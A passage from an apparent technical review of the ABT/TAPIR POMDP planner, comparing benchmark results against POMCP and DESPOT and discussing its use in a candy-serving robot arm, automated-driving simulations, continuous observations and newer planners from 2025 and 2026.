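Klimenko and colleagues compared rewards more fairly by giving both TAPIR and POMCP one second per step on two standard problems. In Tag, a robot chases a fleeing target through 29 cells and can see it only when both are in the same cell. In RockSample[n, k], a rover on an n by n grid looks for good samples among k rocks, using a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. RockSample[7,8] has 12,544 states and RockSample[11,11] has 247,808.

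They ran each problem first with a fixed model and then with obstacles that appeared or disappeared every 2 to 4 seconds, at one second per step. The scores are averages over 2,000 runs.

| Task | Model | POMCP | TAPIR | TAPIR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Fixed | −7.33 ± 0.24 | −6.72 ± 0.24 | 0.61 |
| | Changing | −7.75 ± 0.30 | −7.50 ± 0.23 | 0.25 |
| RockSample[7,8] | Fixed | 16.92 ± 0.48 | 21.23 ± 0.19 | 4.31 |
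| | Changing | 17.07 ± 0.21 | 21.22 ± 0.28 | 4.15 |
| RockSample[11,11] | Fixed | 18.94 ± 0.94 | 21.36 ± 0.21 | 2.42 |
| | Changing | 17.49 ± 0.24 | 20.73 ± 0.29 | 3.24 |

TAPIR leads in all six comparisons, although its lead on Tag with a changing model is within the margin of error. However, Silver and Veness had published better RockSample scores for POMCP, 20.71 on the smaller problem and 20.01 on the larger. Klimenko and colleagues report these scores but write that they could not reproduce them even after extensive tuning. Against the published scores, TAPIR's lead with a fixed model falls from 4.31 to 0.52 on the smaller problem and from 2.42 to 1.35 on the larger.

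Ye and colleagues later ran POMCP themselves, also with one second per step, and got 16.80 and 18.10, so the lower scores are probably not due to careless tuning. They suggest that their results may differ from the published ones because of different experimental settings and computers.

### What the comparisons isolate

Unlike POMCP, ABT reuses episodes and repairs them after a change. It also uses different heuristics and may use a different backup rule. Any of these differences could explain a higher score for ABT.

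A model that never changes needs no repair, so the fixed-model tests help to show how much of TAPIR's lead comes from other causes. On RockSample[7,8], TAPIR leads by 4.31 with a fixed model and by 4.15 when obstacles appear and disappear. With a changing model, the lead grows by 0.82 on RockSample[11,11] and shrinks by 0.36 on Tag, but both differences are within their margins of error. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from something other than repair. Repair may still have helped to preserve it, since without repair TAPIR would have had to restart or work from outdated episodes.

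The RockSample lead may not even come from reuse. Ye and colleagues' own solver, DESPOT, builds a new tree at every step from a fixed number of sampled scenarios. With one second per step and a fixed model, it scored 20.93 on the smaller problem and 21.75 on the larger, close to TAPIR's 21.23 and 21.36. Like TAPIR, it used a solution to the fully observable problem. The experiments ran on different computers, but they suggest that one second is enough to plan well on RockSample from scratch, given a good heuristic. If so, restarting TAPIR after each change might have lowered its scores only slightly.

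The 2023 paper on Voronoi trees comes closest to a controlled test of ABT's components. Hoerger and colleagues took POMCPOW, a relative of POMCP for continuous problems, and added tree reuse and Bellman backups, separately and together. They ran each version 1,000 times, giving it one second to plan each step. In the Pushbox tasks, a robot knocks a puck into a goal. In the Parking tasks, a vehicle unsure of its starting place has to enter a narrow gap.

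| Version of POMCPOW | Pushbox 2D | Pushbox 3D | Parking 2D | Parking 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1 | 3.6 | −5.1 | −25.7 |
| With reuse | 270.6 | 203.7 | −5.2 | −22.8 |
| With Bellman backups | 300.6 | 128.8 | 24.2 | −10.4 |
| With both | 314.2 | 245.7 | 27.7 | 8.8 |

Reuse alone raised the Pushbox scores by about 190 and 200 points but had almost no effect on Parking 2D, where the improvement came from the backup rule. If TAPIR used Bellman backups in 2014, they may explain part of its lead over POMCP. In her 2021 survey, Kurniawati also attributes some of ABT's speed to how it backs up values after each simulation. The models did not change in Hoerger and colleagues' test, so it provides no evidence about repair.

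Neither the 2013 nor the 2014 paper compares ABT with a version of itself that restarts after each change. That comparison would isolate the effect of repair, because both versions would share the same heuristics, backup rule and code. TAPIR already has an option to replan from scratch, so the experiment would need little new programming. Testing a third version that kept the old episodes without correcting them would show how much harm outdated values do. The steps just after a change would be the most informative, since a planner that restarts has had the least time to catch up.

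The result would depend on how much of the policy each change affects. Klimenko and colleagues concede that POMCP would do better if nearly the whole policy had to change, because it spends no time on repair. They did not measure how large a change has to be before replanning is the better choice.

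## What the method offers robots in operation

In May 2018, ABT controlled a robot arm that served candy to visitors at two robotics conferences. A visitor put a cup anywhere on a table, and the robot had to pick it up, scoop candy into it from a box and set it down without spilling. In *POMDP-Based Candy Server*, Hoerger, Song and colleagues (2019) report about 150 runs over seven days, 98 per cent of them successful. Kurniawati co-wrote the paper.

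*A distributed, any-time robot architecture for robust manipulation*, which she also co-wrote, with Snoswell, Dewanto and others, gives a different count. It estimates that the robot completed the task more than 1,000 times over two weeks, again with about 98 per cent success. If the smaller count is right, the robot failed about three times, and its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per cent. The most common failure was the cup slipping in the gripper.

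### The candy-serving robot

The arm had six joints. Object positions estimated from the camera on the robot's head were off by about 3 cm on average, roughly the radius of the cup. Calibrating the camera's position would have reduced the error, but Hoerger and colleagues found this tedious and relied on the planner to handle the error instead.

They ran ABT through OPPT and split the task into four POMDPs: picking up the cup, moving it to the box, scooping, and putting it back. In the first, a state consists of the six joint angles, the position and orientation of the cup, whether the gripper is open and whether it holds the cup. The robot has 15 basic actions. It can turn any joint a fixed amount in either direction, open or close the gripper, or scan the table. It gains 1,750 points for a successful grasp and loses 250 for a collision, 50 for a scan and 3 for an ordinary movement.

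After the conferences, the team tested the first stage, picking up the cup, more systematically. In some runs, a person moved the cup to random places while the robot was reaching for it.

| Planner | Conditions | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABT | Cup not moved | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| | Cup moved 2 times | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| | Cup moved 4 times | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| | Cup moved 6 times | 18 of 20 | 90% |
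| | One obstacle on the table | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| | Three obstacles on the table | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| ABT without macro-actions | Cup moved once | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Deterministic planner | Cup not moved | 7 of 20 | 35% |

These rates imply three failures in the 80 runs without obstacles. Hoerger and colleagues describe two of these failures. In one, a scan gave a completely wrong position for the cup, and the robot knocked it off the table while reaching for it. In the other, the cup slipped, toppled and rolled off.

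The deterministic planner computed a path to the cup's most likely position and closed the gripper there, which often failed because of the 3 cm error. ABT approached more carefully and often nudged the cup before grasping it, which reduced the uncertainty about where the cup was relative to the hand. Snoswell and colleagues note that nobody had programmed this behaviour. The comparison shows that ignoring uncertainty hurts performance on this task, but not that ABT would beat a simpler controller that kept correcting its aim.

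The robot also depended on two macro-actions, routines that the planner treats as single actions. One scans the table and moves the gripper close to the cup. The other tries to grasp the cup and, by a rule the engineers supplied, scans again if the grasp fails. Without these macro-actions, the robot never scanned again after a failed grasp, because ABT could not search far enough ahead to reach the benefit of a scan. A scan carries an immediate 50-point penalty and helps only once the gripper is back near the cup.

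### Planning while the arm moves

If ABT planned only between movements, the robot would have to pause after each one. Hoerger and colleagues avoided most of this delay by running two processes during each movement.

When the arm started to move, the first process prepared the belief update by running the particles through the simulator to predict the result. Once the real observation arrived, the process only had to weight each particle by how well it fit that observation.

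The second process kept planning by sampling new episodes that started with the movement already under way. This improved the part of the tree the robot was about to enter. The process had at least 0.7 seconds for this, the duration of the shortest action. As a result, the robot waited less than 0.1 seconds between receiving an observation and starting its next action.

Sometimes the real observation had no matching branch in the tree. ABT then restarted planning from scratch, so the earlier episodes saved no time.

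### A moved cup and a changed model

Moving the cup changes the state of the world but not the model, because the cup's position is already a hidden variable in the POMDP. The robot can correct its belief by scanning. The model would change if, for example, a worn joint made the arm overshoot. ABT would then have to repair the stored episodes in which the arm used that joint.

The model of the picking task assumed that the cup stays still until the robot touches it, so it didn't allow for people moving it. If a scan found the cup 30 cm from where the robot expected it, few particles would fit the observation, and the tree would probably have no branch for it. So the robot probably recovered by scanning and restarting, without repairing the tree.

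Moving an obstacle during a run would have been a better test of repair. The planner treated obstacles as fixed boxes, enlarged by the average position error, so a moved obstacle would have changed the model. Hoerger and colleagues say ABT can adapt when the model changes, but they report no test of this. The demonstration is mainly evidence that ABT can handle uncertainty already in its model.

Kurniawati and her co-authors use "robust" in this sense when they say they hope the project will guide others in applying "this robust method of decision making under uncertainty to physical robots". Their evidence for robustness is that the robot kept working despite poor position estimates, clutter and "playful" users.

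### Automated driving

Researchers have also applied ABT to automated driving. Constantin Hubmann's 2019 thesis, *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, deals with city traffic, where a car cannot measure other drivers' intentions and other objects may block its view. *Tutorial on Sampling-based POMDP-planning for Automated Driving* (2020), by Bey, Tratz and colleagues, summarises three studies in which Hubmann and co-authors used ABT. In these, the car doesn't know where other drivers are heading at a crossroads, whether they will let it merge, or whether there is something in an area it cannot see. Each unknown is a hidden variable with a few possible values, and learning more about it changes the car's belief but not the model.

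The tutorial's example is a simulated car travelling at 30 metres per second in fog. A sign warns of a possible obstacle 300 metres ahead, but the car's sensor has a range of only 150 metres and sometimes gives false readings. Using TAPIR, the car should slow down until it has determined whether the road is clear.

Whether it did so depended heavily on the exploration constant c. When c was too low, the search sometimes missed possible crashes. Setting c too high spread the 5,000 episodes over so many branches that the search did not reach far enough ahead for the car to brake in time, and the highest setting led to 43 crashes. Bey and colleagues also found that averaging the returns, which they describe as TAPIR's default, made the car brake too early, so they switched to the toolkit's option of passing the best action's value up the tree.

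In *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024) used TAPIR with traffic recorded from the air at a roundabout and a three-way junction. In their simulations, the automated car replaced a real car that had given way. The other cars followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to it. With suitable settings, the automated car avoided collisions. At the roundabout, it often crashed when ABT used 500 or fewer episodes per step, or 100 or fewer particles.

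In *POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for On-Ramp Highway Merging* (2024), the same two researchers extended the method to lane changes and simulated three scenarios based on German motorway data. They report safe merging in all three, but assumed the other vehicles would stay in their lanes and that the automated car knew its own position and speed exactly.

None of these simulations was designed to test repair. In the fog example, the model never changed, and at the intersections the planner used one fixed rule to predict how other drivers would accelerate. ABT's repair method is also not well suited to traffic, because a car that enters the scene adds its position, speed and destination to the state, and TAPIR cannot add new state variables to stored episodes.

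### When the prediction model is wrong

In the fog example, the planner and the simulated world used the same model. Bey and colleagues call this "a strong assumption" for real driving and suggest adding artificial noise to the planner's model to make it more robust.

*Handling Prediction Model Errors in Planning for Automated Driving Using POMDPs* (Bey, Sackmann and colleagues, 2021) tested a planner whose predictions of other drivers were never exactly right. The planner made these predictions with a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car in front, but machine-learned models controlled the other cars in the simulation.

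The POMDP planner still got into fewer critical situations than a conventional search-based planner, and its driving remained comfortable and efficient. Both planners estimated how each driver behaved, but only the POMDP planner considered the whole range of possible driving styles. If a driver was more aggressive than the most likely estimate, some of its particles probably already represented that style.

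The planner in this study was a variant of POMCP, but ABT also represents its belief with particles and could benefit in the same way. This protection covers only behaviour that at least some particles represent. If drivers obey the stop sign in every particle, the planner will be unprepared for one who ignores it. ABT could then repair its episodes, but only after receiving a better model of that driver.

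### Continuous observations

ABT, like POMCP, was designed for a limited set of possible observations. A laser rangefinder almost never returns exactly the same number twice, so nearly every simulated episode gets its own branch, and the tree becomes very wide and only one step deep.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer showed in 2018 that more computing time does not necessarily solve this problem. If each belief after the first observation contains only one particle, the planner plans as if the true state will soon be known. It therefore assigns no value to gathering information, however many episodes it runs. Their algorithms avoid this by letting many weighted particles share each observation branch.

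ABT's usual remedy is to treat two observations as the same if they differ by less than a threshold. Bey and colleagues tested this in a second version of the fog example, in which the obstacle could be anywhere along a two-kilometre stretch. With a threshold of 1 metre, the tree was too shallow for the car to brake in time in every run. With a large threshold, one belief covered a long stretch of road, and some of its episodes ended safely before reaching the obstacle, which made a dangerous action look good. After the researchers chose suitable settings and added a heuristic that simulated the rest of the drive, the car avoided the obstacle in all 50 runs.

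In the same example, ABT ran short of particles that matched the observations, with hardly any left near the right place when the car first detected the obstacle. A standard particle filter would regularly replace lost particles, but in ABT new particles have no stored episodes. TAPIR therefore had to create new particles and rebuild the tree almost from scratch, just when the car needed to decide how hard to brake.

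### What a deployed robot still needs

ABT can't repair anything until another program detects that the model has changed. An observation with no branch in the tree is weak evidence of a change, because the search may have sampled too few episodes. Suppose the elderly woman in the home used to stop at one spot on one pass in ten, and a new armchair makes her stop there on nine passes in ten. One stop could easily be chance. Three stops in a row have a probability of 0.1 per cent under the old model and about 73 per cent under the new one, but by then the robot has planned with the wrong model for three passes.

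The robot also needs a correct replacement for the old model. It may know that the woman now stops at the armchair but not how long she will sit there. If the new model is wrong, ABT will repair its episodes to match the wrong predictions.

Computing time also limits the method. At the roundabout, Kollarčík and Hanzálek's default settings took 75 per cent of the available time with one-second steps, 125 per cent with half-second steps and 300 per cent with quarter-second steps. On their laptop, only the version with one-second steps could have run in a real car. For a robot arm, finding the affected episodes may also be slow, because the state in the picking task has 14 variables and the search-time bound for ABT's range tree is already of little use with five.

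Even with a correct model and enough time, ABT maximises expected reward without limiting the risk of a rare disaster. Kollarčík and Hanzálek's reward function deducts 1,000 points for driving 2 metres per second below the target speed for five steps, and 10,000 for a crash. A planner with these penalties would choose a 9 per cent risk of crashing over that delay.

A larger penalty helps only if the search finds the crash. If ABT tries an action in 750 episodes and the action has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash, there is a 47 per cent chance that none of those episodes includes a crash. In that case, a penalty of any size has no effect on the estimate. In the fog example, the penalty for a crash was a million points, and the car still crashed when the settings were badly chosen.

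A deployed robot therefore needs a separate safety system that can overrule the planner, for example by ensuring that a car can always stop within the distance it can see. The candy robot relied partly on people for safety. Snoswell and colleagues recommend a wireless emergency button for mobile robots, because a button on the robot requires someone to stay close by.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

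GNPF-kCT, a planner that Kurniawati developed with Yongbo Chen and others, handles the addition of new state variables, a change that ABT's repair excludes. In *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain*, a robot looks for an item in a cluttered room and adds variables to the state whenever it discovers another object. The planner stores its simulated episodes as ABT does. When the robot discovers an object, the planner adds the object's state and the resulting observations to each step of the stored episodes, then rebuilds the tree from them.

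The method extends old episodes but leaves their stored rewards and the states of already known objects unchanged. The researchers accept that this is an approximation, since a new object can affect what the robot should believe about the others. They tested the planner in simulation with two kinds of robot and in real offices, and report that it found objects faster and more reliably than other POMDP planners and methods based on large language models.

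Related questions arise for AlphaZero-style planners, which use a trained neural network to guide a tree search. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained such a planner on small mazes and then moved the openings in the walls. The search used the new maze, but the network's output still reflected the old one. Their modified planner kept part of its tree from one step to the next, always followed the best current estimate, and blocked paths that returned to a place already visited. It outperformed the standard version in every changed maze.

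Keeping the tree helped most when the planner had little time, while blocking loops was essential at every time limit tested. But each maze stayed the same during a run, and the planner always had its current location. Tamassia and Böhmer warn that reuse could be "less effective or even detrimental" if the maze kept changing and the planner did not account for the changes. ABT's repair is meant to solve this problem.

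*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) presents a way to save time by working out when a robot can safely carry out several actions without replanning. The planner calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action. It gets the lower bound by assuming the robot ignores some future observations, and the upper bound by assuming the robot learns the true state at some future steps. If going right is worth at least 55 and going left at most 50, the robot should go right, and the planner doesn't need the exact values. Similar bounds on later steps can show that replanning would not change the next few actions.

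This guarantee applies only to the model the planner was given. If someone blocks the route after the robot has committed to several actions, the bounds no longer hold, and a robot that has skipped replanning may respond later than one that plans at every step.
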